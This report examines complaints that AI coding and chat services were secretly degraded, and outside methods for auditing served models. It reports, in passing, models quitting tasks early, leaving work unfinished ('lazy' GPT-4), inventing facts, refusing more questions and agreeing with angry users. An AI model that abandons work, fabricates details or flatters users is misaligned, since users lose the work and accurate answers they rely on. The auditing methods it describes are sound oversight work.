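- Vanik wrote a script that stops Claude from quitting early when it uses phrases such as "good stopping point". It fired 173 times in the 17 days after 8 March and never before. But he wrote it in response to such incidents, and if he installed it around 8 March, it couldn't have fired earlier.
- API requests rose 80-fold from February to March, and their estimated cost from $345 to $42,121. But the February figures show 5,608 prompts and only 1,498 requests, and each prompt needs at least one request. Most of February's requests must be missing.
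- The length of the reasoning supposedly began to vary by time of day, with an 8.8-fold difference between the best and worst hours, up from 2.6-fold. The best hour had only 13 blocks and the next best had 50. Without those two hours, the difference is still 2.6-fold.

The postmortem confirms that Claude Code was thinking less by default in March and that the complaints had real causes. The caching bug was active only in the last week of the logs. Vanik interrupted Claude about twice as often in that final period as in the weeks before, which is consistent with a model that keeps losing track of its plan. The length limits were introduced two weeks after the logs end. InfoQ writes that the audit's symptoms "align closely" with Anthropic's three causes, but the dates rule out those causes for much of the decline.

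### A cause missing from the postmortem

Cherny himself found a better possible explanation for the problems in February. In a second comment as bcherny, he reported on five transcripts from another user, whose sessions had all requested high effort. Claude had invented several facts, including a version number for the payment company Stripe's API. It had done no reasoning on exactly those turns, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny suspected that adaptive thinking was allocating too little reasoning to some turns, and suggested turning it off. One user replied that this made a huge difference, but another still got poor results.

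The postmortem doesn't mention this problem. *Thinking Depth Regression* suggests that the caching bug may have caused it. That seems unlikely, because the caching bug removed old reasoning from later prompts, whereas Cherny described turns that produced no reasoning at all. Five transcripts are too few to show how common the problem was, and Anthropic hasn't said what its investigation found.

InfoQ reports another complaint from Reddit, that Claude Code hands tasks to the smaller Haiku model more often than users expect. Users can see when this happens only in the detailed logs. A programmer who has chosen Opus could blame it for work that Haiku did.

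### The benchmark with 24 new tasks

On 12 April, the company BridgeMind posted that Opus 4.6 had dropped from 83.3 to 68.3 percent on BridgeBench, its test of how often models make things up. BridgeMind called this proof of nerfing, and the post spread widely.

Paul Calcraft, a software and AI researcher, pointed out that the first score came from six tasks and the second from 30. On the six tasks that both runs included, the score had gone from 87.6 to 85.4 percent, and most of that difference came from a single answer that BridgeMind hadn't tested again. If all 30 tasks counted equally, Opus 4.6 averaged about 64 percent on the 24 new ones. They were simply harder for it. (VentureBeat doesn't explain why the first run scored 83.3 percent in one comparison and 87.6 in the other.)

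By Anthropic's dates, 12 April also fell in a gap when none of the three changes was active. Some complaints from that week may still have been right. A new version of Claude Code fixed the caching bug, so people who left an old session running may have kept the bug for days, and individual subscribers may still have been on medium effort.

*Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) cites two more measurements. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47 percent drop in the quality of Claude's code, based on defects, security problems and completed tasks. Nolan gives no further details of the method. The security company Veracode found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52 percent of coding tasks, compared with 51 percent for Opus 4.1 and 50 percent for Sonnet 4.5. Those figures compare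 different models, so they can't show whether any of them got worse in March.

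## User claims of deliberate downgrading, checked against the outcome

On 14 April 2026, during the Claude Code complaints, Flowhat Blog (2026) called the accusation that Anthropic had secretly nerfed Claude "still not proven". Nine days later, Anthropic confirmed that Claude Code had got worse, but not that it had weakened Claude on purpose. Users who say "nerfed" are claiming both that the answers got worse and that the company deliberately and quietly caused the decline. Since 2023, the evidence has supported the first claim much better than the second.

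People often rely on a motive to conclude that a chatbot's decline was deliberate. Instapundit's *Is Anthropic ‘nerfing’ Claude?* quotes VentureBeat's report that some users suspected Anthropic of throttling Claude when demand was heavy. The post notes that Anthropic may have lost $6 billion the year before, and ends with "Maybe something had to give." A motive makes deliberate weakening more plausible, but Anthropic had the same motive in the months when customers were happy, so it can't explain why Claude got worse in March.

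### GPT-4 becomes "dumber", then "lazy"

The first big wave of complaints came in mid-2023, a few months after GPT-4's release, when users accused OpenAI of making it "dumber". According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, OpenAI denied making significant changes to its models after release. But Peter Welinder, then an OpenAI vice president, wrote on X in July 2023 that OpenAI made each new version of GPT-4 smarter than the last. He guessed that people notice more flaws as they use a model more heavily.

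Welinder acknowledged that there were new versions. A new version can be better on average but worse at what a particular customer needs, so his denial and the complaints could both be right. Outside measurements from that summer did find differences between versions, though people dispute what they mean. His guess about heavy use is plausible but hard to test. If he is right, heavy users will complain most, but they would also complain most about a real decline, because they have more chances to run into it.

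By December 2023 users had a more specific complaint, that GPT-4 had become "lazy". They said that when they asked for a program, it would write an outline and leave a comment telling them to fill in the rest. OpenAI replied from ChatGPT's X account that it had heard the feedback, had not updated the model since 11 November, and "certainly" didn't intend the laziness. It later added that the problem might affect only some prompts, and that customers and staff could take a long time to notice such patterns.

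The date in that reply rules out a new model in December, but the model of 11 November could have been lazier from its first day, and users may have needed a few weeks to compare their experiences. OpenAI's remedy fits this explanation, since in January 2024 it released a new preview of GPT-4 Turbo that it said should reduce laziness. The most likely cause is therefore an unintended side effect of a model update, although OpenAI never published a diagnosis.

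Users proposed a stranger explanation, the "winter break" hypothesis. ChatGPT's system prompt includes the current date, and the model may have learned from human writing to put off work in December, as people do. Rob Lynch, a developer, tested this by sending GPT-4 Turbo the same programming task through the API, with a system prompt that gave the date as either May or December. He collected 477 answers for each month. The May answers averaged 4,298 characters and the December answers 4,086. Chance alone would produce such a gap less than once in four million tries.

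Ian Arawjo, a computer scientist, tried to reproduce Lynch's result and found no significant difference. A failed replication is weak evidence against an effect unless its sample is large. Lynch's figures imply that individual answers varied by about 630 characters around their average, so a replication with 80 answers for each month would miss a real difference of 212 characters about four times in ten.

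But the original result doesn't establish the hypothesis either. Lynch compared two prompts on one task, and changing almost any word in a prompt might shift the average length a little. To attribute the difference to December, he would have needed to test the other ten months and a variety of tasks. The gap was also only 5 percent, while users were complaining about programs with whole sections missing. The hypothesis is a weak explanation of the laziness, though it is a good illustration of how an answer could change with the date while the weights, servers and settings stayed the same.

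### OpenAI looks for ghosts in Codex

In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI assigned some of its best engineers full time to investigate many complaints from users that Codex had got worse around the launch of the GPT-5-Codex model on 15 September. OpenAI had found nothing wrong in its own use of Codex or in its main product metrics. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), written by the head of Codex, Thibault Sottiaux ("Tibo"), and his team, describes the investigation.

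The engineers began by simplifying the system. They moved all OpenAI staff onto the setup that customers used and removed more than 60 feature flags, switches that turn a piece of code on or off. They also changed the feedback command so they could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that produced it. A small squad then spent a working week proposing possible causes and trying to rule each one out.

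They found no single large fault that would explain a steady decline. They did find several small problems:

- Some older hardware did slightly worse in tests. A statistical analysis of which users kept coming back gave this some support, and OpenAI took the hardware out of service.
- More sessions were using compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a summary. Tests confirmed that performance fell with each compaction in a session.
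- When GPT-5-Codex failed to edit a file, it sometimes deleted the file and wrote it again, which could go badly if something interrupted it halfway.
- A bug in constrained sampling, which limits the tokens the engine may choose so that the output fits a required format, made the model switch languages in mid-sentence. OpenAI thought it affected fewer than 0.25 percent of sessions.

Only the last of these is clearly a serving fault, though the hardware problem may be one too. Compaction worked largely as designed, but OpenAI's implementation summarized earlier summaries, so losses built up. If each summary kept 90 percent of the important details, about 73 percent would remain after three rounds. A programmer whose project had grown since August would go through more compactions and get worse help, even if OpenAI had changed nothing. Customers were also connecting more outside tools to Codex,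 and OpenAI's tests favored minimal setups.

The engineers ruled out several other possible causes. They tested every version of the Codex program from 0.40 onward, along with two months of changes to the prompt, and found no regression. They also concluded that two extra newline characters accidentally added around the list of tools made no difference.

Many users probably did get worse answers than before, for reasons that differed from person to person. OpenAI found no support for the complaint that Codex as a whole was in steady decline, but it was investigating itself. Tibo also doesn't say how large the hardware effect or the loss from compaction was, so an outsider can't work out how much of the discontent these findings explain.

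### Two issues in May, "juice" in July

OpenAI made its next admission faster but with less explanation. Pingoru's *GPT5.5 Performance Degradation* (2026), a copy of the company's status entry, shows that OpenAI began investigating reports of GPT-5.5 "performing worse for some users" at 16:11 UTC on 15 May and had applied a remedy by 00:35. AI Scroll quotes Sottiaux's announcement that the team had fixed "two issues that could explain this degradation" in Codex over roughly the last 48 hours. OpenAI didn't say what the issues were, so they could have been serving faults or badly chosen settings. Complaints about GPT-5.5 from before those 48 hours remain unexplained.

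Two months later, within days of GPT-5.6 Sol's release in July 2026, users accused OpenAI of turning down the model's "juice". This is OpenAI's internal name for a value that controls how much a model thinks before it answers. Users know of it because it has appeared in the hidden instructions that some models receive.

According to Willison (2026), Sottiaux announced changes on 12 July that would make Sol "more efficient across the board", so that customers' allowances would last longer. He didn't mention juice. In the OpenAI forum thread *Confused about Codex limit usage after GPT-5.6 release (Plus plan)*, a customer recalls that Sottiaux attributed Sol's heavy use of allowances to higher juice and more frequent tool use, and that an optimization was supposed to cut usage by about 18 percent.

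Lowering the juice would be an easy way to get such a saving, because a model that thinks less produces fewer tokens. But better caching or fewer unnecessary tool calls would also save money without reducing the model's thinking, so the announcement is compatible with the accusation but doesn't confirm it. According to some reports, OpenAI described the lower value as a temporary experiment. If so, this is the episode closest to nerfing in the full sense, since OpenAI would have reduced the thinking of a model it had just sold to people and told them only about the efficiency. It would still matter whether OpenAI expected the answers to get worse, because engineers can cut thinking that they believe, rightly or wrongly, is wasted.

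### How often the complaints were right

| Complaint | Did answers get worse? | Was it deliberate and undisclosed? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 "dumber", 2023 | Disputed | OpenAI denied it |
| GPT-4 "lazy", late 2023 | Yes, for some prompts | Unintended, according to OpenAI |
| Claude, August and September 2025 | Yes | No, three serving bugs |
| Codex, autumn 2025 | Somewhat, for some users | No sign of it |
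| Claude Code, March and April 2026 | Yes | Two deliberate changes and one bug; a dialog disclosed the lower default |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex, May 2026 | Yes, for some users | Unknown |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's juice, July 2026 | Unknown | Possibly |
| GPT-5.6 routing, August 2026 | Yes, for some users | A bug, alongside deliberate account checks |

In six of the eight cases, the company agreed that something had gone wrong. That proportion can't be applied to complaints in general, since these cases are well known largely because a company investigated and reported a problem. Most complaints are never investigated, and nobody has counted the ones that didn't lead to a confirmed problem.

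The last column is also biased, because nearly everything in it comes from the companies, and a company that had secretly weakened a model to save money would be unlikely to publish a postmortem about it. The lack of admissions is therefore weak evidence that companies don't deliberately downgrade models. The bugs are better evidence that users can't recognize deliberate downgrading. In August 2025, users were just as sure that Anthropic was cheating them, but Anthropic's account of the compiler bug is far too detailed and awkward to be a convenient excuse.

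### Anthropic's two denials

In its 2025 postmortem, Anthropic wrote that it never reduces model quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load". In April 2026, as AI Scroll quotes it, the company wrote that "we never intentionally degrade our models". The later statement covers intentional degradation for any reason, while the earlier one covers only the three reasons it lists.

Anthropic's 2025 sentence rules out reducing quality because of demand, load or time of day, but not for other reasons, such as speed or safety. The 2026 sentence covers degradation for any reason, but only if it is intentional, and it refers to "our models" rather than quality. Flowhat Blog merged the two, reporting that Anthropic does not "intentionally" reduce quality for those three reasons. This is weaker than either original because it keeps both restrictions.

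On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort to shorten long waits and use less of users' allowances.

On a narrow reading, this fits the 2025 sentence. The effort setting determined how long Claude thought, whether or not the servers were busy, and the new default was the same at all hours. Anthropic also denied that a shortage of computing power was behind the change. The change fits less well on a broader reading. Allowances exist because many people want limited computing power, so a change made partly to save allowances is indirectly connected to demand. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's API had recently been available 98.95 percent of the time, against an industry standard of 99.99 percent. Over a month, that is about seven and a half hours of downtime instead of four minutes. A company in that position benefits when its models produce fewer tokens, even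 if it made the change for another reason.

Whether the 2026 sentence is true depends on what "intentionally" means. Anthropic lowered the default on purpose and expected slightly worse answers, but its aim was to make Claude faster. Philosophers distinguish what people intend from what they merely foresee. A dentist who pulls a tooth foresees the pain but doesn't aim to cause it, and few patients would say the dentist intentionally hurt them. If Anthropic meant "intentionally" in this sense, the sentence is true. Some customers would say that anyone who knowingly makes a product worse does so intentionally, which would make the sentence false. The sentence can also be defended by taking "our models" to mean the weights, which Anthropic didn't change. That defense is correct, but it doesn't address the quality of the answers customers were paying for.

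The narrow readings seem closer to what Anthropic meant, and it did tell users about the new default. In the September 2025 notice that Willison reproduced, Anthropic had already denied only deliberate reductions, so the 2026 wording shouldn't be read as a retreat prompted by the March change. In neither sentence did Anthropic promise customers that the answers would stay as good as they were, which is what most of them wanted to know.

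### Asking the model

Users often try to check whether a model has been downgraded by asking it which version it is or what its "juice" (reasoning effort setting) is. The model can't inspect either directly. Its answer can come from text in its prompt or from whatever reply its training makes likely.

The "juice" number a model reports can be evidence of its setting. If OpenAI puts the number in the hidden instructions, the model may copy it. But a model with no such number in its prompt may make one up, and the reply looks the same. xAI's Grok gave its juice as 9001, which is a reference to an old internet joke about a power level "over 9000" and presumably not a setting.

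Repetition helps to distinguish a number in the chatbot's instructions from an invented one. Suppose a user opens 20 new conversations and gets 48 every time at medium effort and 96 every time at high effort. An invented number would probably vary more, and there would be no reason to expect it to follow the effort setting. If 48 then became 32 overnight, the user would have decent evidence that the instructions had changed, but not that the answers were worse. A screenshot of one reply can't show that the number is real or that it has changed.

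A chatbot's confession is even weaker evidence. In *Confused about Codex limit usage after GPT-5.6 release (Plus plan)*, a user reports that Sol "admitted to being helpless" after using 20 percent of a weekly allowance on a routine analysis. Sol had cited a screenshot as confirmation, but it was repeating evidence already in the conversation, and models tend to agree with angry users.

### Declines that need no change

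Suppose a programmer gives a model 20 tasks a week, and the model has an 80 percent chance of succeeding at each. The average week has four failures, but about 3 percent of weeks will have eight or more by chance. With 100,000 such programmers, about 3,200 will see at least twice the usual number of failures in a given week. If one in 50 of them posts about it, a forum gets 64 complaints about a model that hasn't changed. About 6,900 programmers will have at most one failure that week, but they are less likely to post that the company has secretly improved the model.

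The AI Downside's *'Gotten Lazy'* (2026), a collection of Reddit complaints from late August 2026, says that forum complaints "skew toward the annoyed" and calls itself a snapshot. But it treats two Perplexity users' complaints, one about shorter answers and one about failures on spreadsheets, as signs of the same decline. Perplexity has so many customers that two complaints in a week are very weak evidence of a decline.

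Chance can also make a new model seem to get worse. If 1,000 people each try it on three hard tasks, and it has a 50% chance of succeeding at each task, about 125 of them will see it succeed at all three. Those are the people who post glowing reviews on launch day and reorganize their work around it. On their next three tasks, it will succeed at one or two on average, as it would for anyone else. They may then sincerely report that it used to be better. People also give a model harder work once they trust it, which can make it seem worse too.

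Memory is an unreliable baseline. In *The illusion of moral decline*, Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023) found that people in at least 60 countries believe morality is declining, although people's ratings of their own contemporaries have stayed about the same over time. They attribute the illusion to the prominence of bad news and to bad memories losing their emotional force faster than good ones. Nobody seems to have shown the same effect with chatbots, but a user who compares an irritating answer today with a general impression of last spring's answers is in a similar position.

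Sometimes the baseline was unusual. A Reddit user in The AI Downside complained in August that Codex's five-hour limit ran out in less than an hour. OpenAI had temporarily suspended that limit in July as a gift. Anyone who got used to having no five-hour limit in July would find August restrictive, even if the limit had returned unchanged.

Companies should still investigate complaints. Users' random bad weeks fall at different times, so they produce a steady low level of complaints and can't explain why many strangers have trouble on the same day. A viral accusation can. In April 2026, BridgeMind's faulty benchmark comparison spread and gave people a reason to reinterpret their own bad sessions. A sudden rise in complaints is more convincing evidence of a real problem if it begins before any widely shared post and people describe the same odd symptom without having read each other's reports.

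The size of the reported change also matters. One customer in the forum thread on Codex limits accepted that similar tasks could differ by 20 or 30 percent in token use. But that customer had gone from using one weekly allowance in a day to using two in half a day, about four times as fast. Variation between single tasks tends to average out over a day's work, so chance is a poor explanation. The customer took the increase on two accounts as further evidence, but one person was using both for the same kind of work, so a change in that work would have shown up on both. The customer also allowed for an accounting bug, which is more careful than most such posts.

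The best complaints compare two things at the same time, so they don't rely on memory. A DeepSeek user in *‘Gotten Lazy’* found the model "nerfed" through another company's software but "gold" through DeepSeek's own API. If that impression is right, the cause can't be a general weakening of DeepSeek's model, and is probably the other company's software or the provider behind it. But this is one person's judgment, and the user knew which service produced each answer.

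### What complaints do well

Users have often been wrong about why a chatbot got worse, but they have repeatedly noticed problems before the companies' own monitoring detected them. In August 2025, Claude's customers reported a decline that Anthropic's benchmarks missed. In 2026, Stella Laurenzo posted an analysis of thousands of session logs in a GitHub complaint, eight days before Anthropic fixed the caching bug. Anthropic also restored the higher default effort after users objected. OpenAI's metrics looked healthy throughout the autumn of 2025, and its engineers would presumably have taken longer to find the language-switching bug without the complaints.

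A company's monitoring tends to measure the failures its engineers expected. Customers use the product in ways nobody planned, such as leaving a session open over lunch, and together they try far more combinations of model, hardware and usage pattern than any test suite covers.

User reports are much more useful when they include a record of the request. Suppose a faulty cluster of servers handles 2 percent of Codex traffic, and 100 people complain in a day. If 20 of those complaints trace back to that cluster, when about two would be expected, an engineer knows to look there without reading them. If the same 100 people complained on Reddit, without request records, OpenAI would learn only that they thought Codex had got worse and that some of them believed it was deliberate.

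## Testing a chatbot service from outside

Most users keep no record of a chatbot's earlier answers, so they compare its current replies with what they remember. Someone with API access can send the same prompts at two times and compare the results. The company doesn't have to cooperate, but the tester must have run the first set of prompts before the change.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

One such comparison went viral in July 2023, when many users thought GPT-4 had become dumber. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on eight tasks. OpenAI offered these versions as dated snapshots, so the study could measure the effects of a model update, but it couldn't detect changes OpenAI made to a model without changing its name.

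In one task, the models were asked to reason step by step about whether a number was prime or composite (a product of smaller numbers). The revised paper used 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 percent in March to 51.1 percent in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 to 76.2 percent. GPT-4's average answer shrank from 638 characters to four because the June version gave only the answer, without the reasoning.

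The first version of the paper used only primes, so the correct answer was always yes, as the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". In their view, the model's behavior had changed, but there was no evidence that it had lost an ability. Fine-tuning (cheap further training that companies do regularly) can easily change how a model responds to a particular prompt without removing its abilities.

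The revised figures support Narayanan and Kapoor on the June version, which called 98.7 percent of the numbers composite and so got only about 2 percent of the primes right. The March version's 84 percent may not reflect real skill. About two-thirds of the composite numbers in the range used end in an even digit or a 5, so a model that called those numbers composite and guessed "prime" for everything else would score about 84 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded numbers with small factors, and the March version had no advantage on their set.

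A second arithmetic task is harder to dismiss. A number is "happy" if repeatedly summing the squares of its digits eventually gives 1, and the models had to count the happy numbers in a short interval. When Chen and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6 percent in the March version to 35.2 percent in the June version. Without that request, the versions scored 27 and 32 percent. Only the March version worked through the steps when asked. This fits the distinction between habit and ability, but a customer relying on the step-by-step prompt would have lost more than half of the correct answers.

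On 50 easy problems from the programming site LeetCode, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran and passed the site's tests fell from 52 percent in March to 10 percent in June. The June version had added formatting marks that display code neatly in a chat window but stop it from running. Once the researchers removed the marks, the June score was 70 percent, compared with 52 percent in March. The difference is 35 problems against 26, a gap that chance could produce about 7 percent of the time if the two sets of answers were independent, so it is only weak evidence of improvement.

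GPT-4 also refused more questions. The share it answered fell from 21 percent in March to 5 percent in June on a set of 100 sensitive questions, and from 97.6 to 22.1 percent on opinion-poll questions. Chen and colleagues suspected a stronger safety layer, but either retraining or a separate filter could have produced these numbers.

GPT-3.5's answers to 27 percent of the poll questions changed between March and June. To see how much of that change could come from ordinary sampling, the study also ran each version twice. The two runs differed on 2.8 percent of the questions for the March version and 7 percent for the June version.

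In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, James Zou, one of the researchers, said it is "very difficult to say, in general" whether either model was getting better or worse. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) asked whether such tests measure a property of the model or of the prompt.

### Comparing whole answers

Marking answers right or wrong discards most of the information in them. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) instead tests whether two services produce the same distribution of texts. The tester collects answers to the same prompts from a trusted reference and from the service under test. For an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, the reference can be a copy on the tester's computer. For a closed model such as Claude, the reference has to be the same service at an earlier date.

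The test needs a measure of how similar two answers are. The simplest one that worked well counts the positions at which two answers have the same token:

$$k(y,y') = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}\{y_i = y'_i\}$$

The distance between the services is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which the test averages over the prompts:

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}[k(y_P,y'_P)] + \mathbb{E}[k(y_Q,y'_Q)] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y_P,y_Q)]$$

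The first term is the average similarity between two answers from the reference, the second is the average similarity between two answers from the service, and the third compares one answer from each. Suppose the prompt is "Bees make" and answers are one token long. The reference produces "honey" 80 percent of the time and "wax" 20 percent, while the service produces "honey" 60 percent of the time and "wax" 40 percent. Two reference answers match with probability 0.68, two service answers with probability 0.52, and one of each with probability 0.56. The MMD is therefore 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08. It would be zero if the service had the same probabilities as the reference.

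Two sets of real answers will be a small distance apart even when nothing has changed. To estimate how large a distance chance alone can produce, the tester can pool the answers, split them at random and recalculate the distance, repeating this many times. If fewer than 5 percent of the random splits give a distance at least as large as the real one, the difference is considered statistically significant.

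The measure compares each position separately, so it can miss differences in which words occur together. If one service says "yes, always" half the time and "no, never" the other half, and another says "yes, never" and "no, always" half the time each, the measured distance between them is zero.

Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, each the beginning of a Wikipedia passage, and answers of up to 50 tokens. With ten answers per prompt, the test would typically detect quantization or watermarking about three times in four (its median power was 77.4 percent). A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written. The test had much less power against the mildest change, from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. It could usually detect a small amount of fine-tuning, even when the model was fine-tuned on code and tested with Wikipedia text.

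In the summer of 2024, the researchers tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses that programs send requests to) for four Llama models. Even allowing for either of two common precisions, they found that 11 endpoints differed from the weights Meta had released. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, but the paper discloses this connection and the code is public.

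A difference between two services doesn't necessarily mean that one performs worse. On a programming task, the distance between two services explained only about 39 percent of the variation in the gap between their accuracy scores. Some services were far apart in the test because they gave different wrong answers. The test also doesn't show whether a host has compressed the model on purpose or made a mistake in its sampling code.

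### One token an hour

Some APIs return the model's probabilities for the most likely next tokens along with the text, which gives a tester much more information than the text alone. If the probability of "honey" falls from 0.80 to 0.78, a tester who sees only the chosen words needs about 6,500 answers from before the change and as many from after it to have an 80 percent chance of noticing. Reading the probability directly shows the change almost immediately, with a little noise.

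Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, built a monitoring method on this idea. They send the prompt "x", ask for a single token, and record the logarithms of the probabilities, called logprobs, for the top 5 to 20 candidates. Repeated requests give slightly different values because batches and hardware vary, so the method averages each token's logprob over several requests. It then compares the averages from two periods, $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$, across all $n$ tokens seen:

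$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

In the honey example, suppose "honey" lost two percentage points and "wax" gained them, rising from 0.20 to 0.22. The logprob of "honey" would change by about 0.03 and that of "wax" by about 0.10, so $S$ over those two tokens would be about 0.06. The same shuffling procedure shows whether this value could be noise.

To compare methods, the researchers made 290 slightly altered versions of five small models by training them a little further, deleting some weights or adding random noise. They measured how well each method separated altered models from originals, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

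| Method | Score | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Logprobs of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs are based on GPT-4.1's prices. Model equality testing scored low, but many of the alterations were tiny, so it might still detect a change large enough to annoy a customer. Logprob tracking could detect a single step of further training, which no user would notice.

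Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 real endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. Using a strict threshold, they found 37 suspected changes, or a little less than one per endpoint per year. All but three affected open-weight models, whose users might expect the most stability. They found none in the 19 OpenAI endpoints.

What had changed is mostly unknown. The team asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply, and two declined to give details, though one of them, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. In one case, the probabilities stayed the same but the tokens attached to them changed, which suggests a superficial change in the software that converts text to tokens.

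A change detected from outside usually comes with no clue to its cause. Chauvin and colleagues say that their method can't distinguish infrastructure changes from model updates. Further training, quantization, a reworded system prompt and a different set of GPUs can all change the probabilities of the first token. An alarm gives the date of a change, but the tester still has to find out what the provider did that day. *Silent Updates* (2026) studies whether companies' public documentation lets outsiders do so.

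The method also requires the provider to return logprobs. In a test of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosts, only 23 percent of responding endpoints returned them. Anthropic's API did not offer them in March 2025, so this method couldn't have caught the Claude bugs of that summer. Even with logprobs, it might have missed the compiler bug, which dropped the most likely token after the model had computed the probabilities. In early August, an hourly request would have reached one of the wrong servers about once every five days, too rarely to change a daily average much.

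*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) avoids the need for logprobs by looking for prompts at which two tokens are nearly tied. Suppose "honey" leads "wax" by 0.01 in the model's scores. At a temperature of 1, the model picks "honey" 50.2 percent of the time, and nobody could notice if the lead reversed. At a temperature of 0.01, the softmax formula magnifies the lead a hundredfold, and the model picks "honey" 73 percent of the time. If a slight change in the model puts "wax" ahead by 0.01, the share of "honey" drops to 27 percent, which a few dozen one-token answers would reveal. On the set of altered models, the method performed about as well as methods that read logprobs and cost a thirtieth as much as the next best text-only test.

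### Looking for a substituted model

Audits for model substitution test only whether the service is running the model it charges for. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried several audit methods and found ways to defeat most of them.

Earlier classifiers had identified which of several models wrote a text with about 98 percent accuracy. Cai and colleagues trained similar classifiers to tell a model from its own quantized copy, but these did no better than chance. Asking the models about their size or precision gave reliable answers less than 5 percent of the time, and a system prompt saying "You are LLaMA" often made other models misstate their identity. Benchmarks also barely separated quantized models from the originals. For example, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2 percent on a general knowledge test at full precision and 77.8 percent at 8 bits.

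Even with the temperature set to zero, a service may not give exactly the same text as a local copy of the model. In 100 trials with two models, the texts never matched exactly, probably because of rounding and differences between inference engines. A mismatch alone therefore does not show fraud.

Partial substitution is harder still to detect. When only a fifth of the answers came from a quantized copy, the MMD test raised the alarm no more often than it would have by chance. The formula explains why. If a fraction $\rho$ of requests go to another model $M$, then

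$$\mathrm{MMD}(P, Q) = \rho^2\,\mathrm{MMD}(P, M)$$

When a fifth of the answers come from the other model ($\rho = 0.2$), only 4 percent of the distance remains. OpenAI's routing fault of August 2026 reportedly sent about 3 percent of turns to a smaller model, which would leave less than a thousandth of the distance. An auditor sampling all of ChatGPT's traffic would have had almost no chance of noticing. But for a subscriber who got the smaller model every time, $\rho$ was 1, and a few hundred prompts could have revealed the substitution if the subscriber had a sample of earlier answers for comparison.

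Other tests don't collect a large sample from the service. *DiFR* (2025) describes one by Zhu and colleagues that takes a single answer per prompt from the service and about 100 from a local copy of the model. It then ranks the service's answer among the local ones by how probable each is under the model. If the service runs the same model in the same way, every rank should be equally common, so a cluster of ranks near one end suggests that the model or the way it is run differs.

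*API-TAIL* (2026) points out that an honest host may use its own temperature, top-p, repetition penalties, default system prompt and inference engine, usually without documenting them. An auditor who compares the service with only one setup will mistake some of these choices for a different model.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports an audit that estimates what share of a chatbot service's answers came from another model. The table shows the results when the tester changed one thing at a time.

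| Change | Estimated share from another model | How often the audit raised a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly different temperature | 0.04 | 8% |
| Much higher temperature | 0.11 | 30% |
| Temperature of zero | 0.30 | 60% |
| Reasoning effort, lowest against highest | 0.14 | 61% |
| Different model for every request | 0.53 | 78% |

The audit handles a small change in temperature well, but a flag is only about 1.3 times as likely after a change of model as after a large change in reasoning effort. For someone who considered the two equally likely beforehand, a flag raises the probability of a model change to only 56 percent. The estimated share substituted distinguishes the two better, although it was only about half even when the substitution was complete.

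Cai and colleagues think the most reliable solution is a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the chip that can prove which weights and software it is running. In their test, using one reduced a busy server's output by about 3 percent. The method needs the host's cooperation and published software to compare against. It also wouldn't rule out serving faults, because the chip certifies which program is running, even if that program contains a bug.

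### Public trackers

A few outsiders publish regular test results for a commercial service. The best-documented tracker is Marginlab's, which tests Claude Code every day. According to FeedBagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*, Marginlab has no ties to the companies that make the models and started the tracker because of Anthropic's September 2025 postmortem.

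Each day, Marginlab's tracker runs 50 tasks from SWE-Bench-Pro, a set of software engineering problems, through the ordinary Claude Code program. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* gives the thresholds above which the tracker reports a change in pass rate as statistically significant. The last column, calculated from those thresholds, shows how large a true drop must be for the tracker to have an 80 percent chance of reporting it.

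| Period | Tasks | Threshold | True drop it would probably catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 50 | 13.8 points | 20 points |
| Week | 350 | 4.8 points | 7 points |
| Four weeks | 1,400 | 2.3 points | 3.3 points |

A true drop exactly as large as the threshold would go unreported about half the time, because chance would push the measured drop below it as often as above. The thresholds for the longer periods may also be slightly too small. Error bars shrink with the square root of the number of tasks, so 13.8 points for a day should become 5.2 for a week and 2.6 for four weeks.

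In early 2026, the tracker showed a statistically significant drop of about 4 percent over a month, according to qwesr123 in *Claude Code daily benchmarks for degradation tracking*. If that means 4 percentage points, the drop is well above the monthly threshold, but that threshold assumes the earlier pass rate is known exactly. If the earlier rate also came from 1,400 tasks and was around 60 percent, a drop would have to exceed 3.6 points to be statistically significant, so 4 points would only just qualify.

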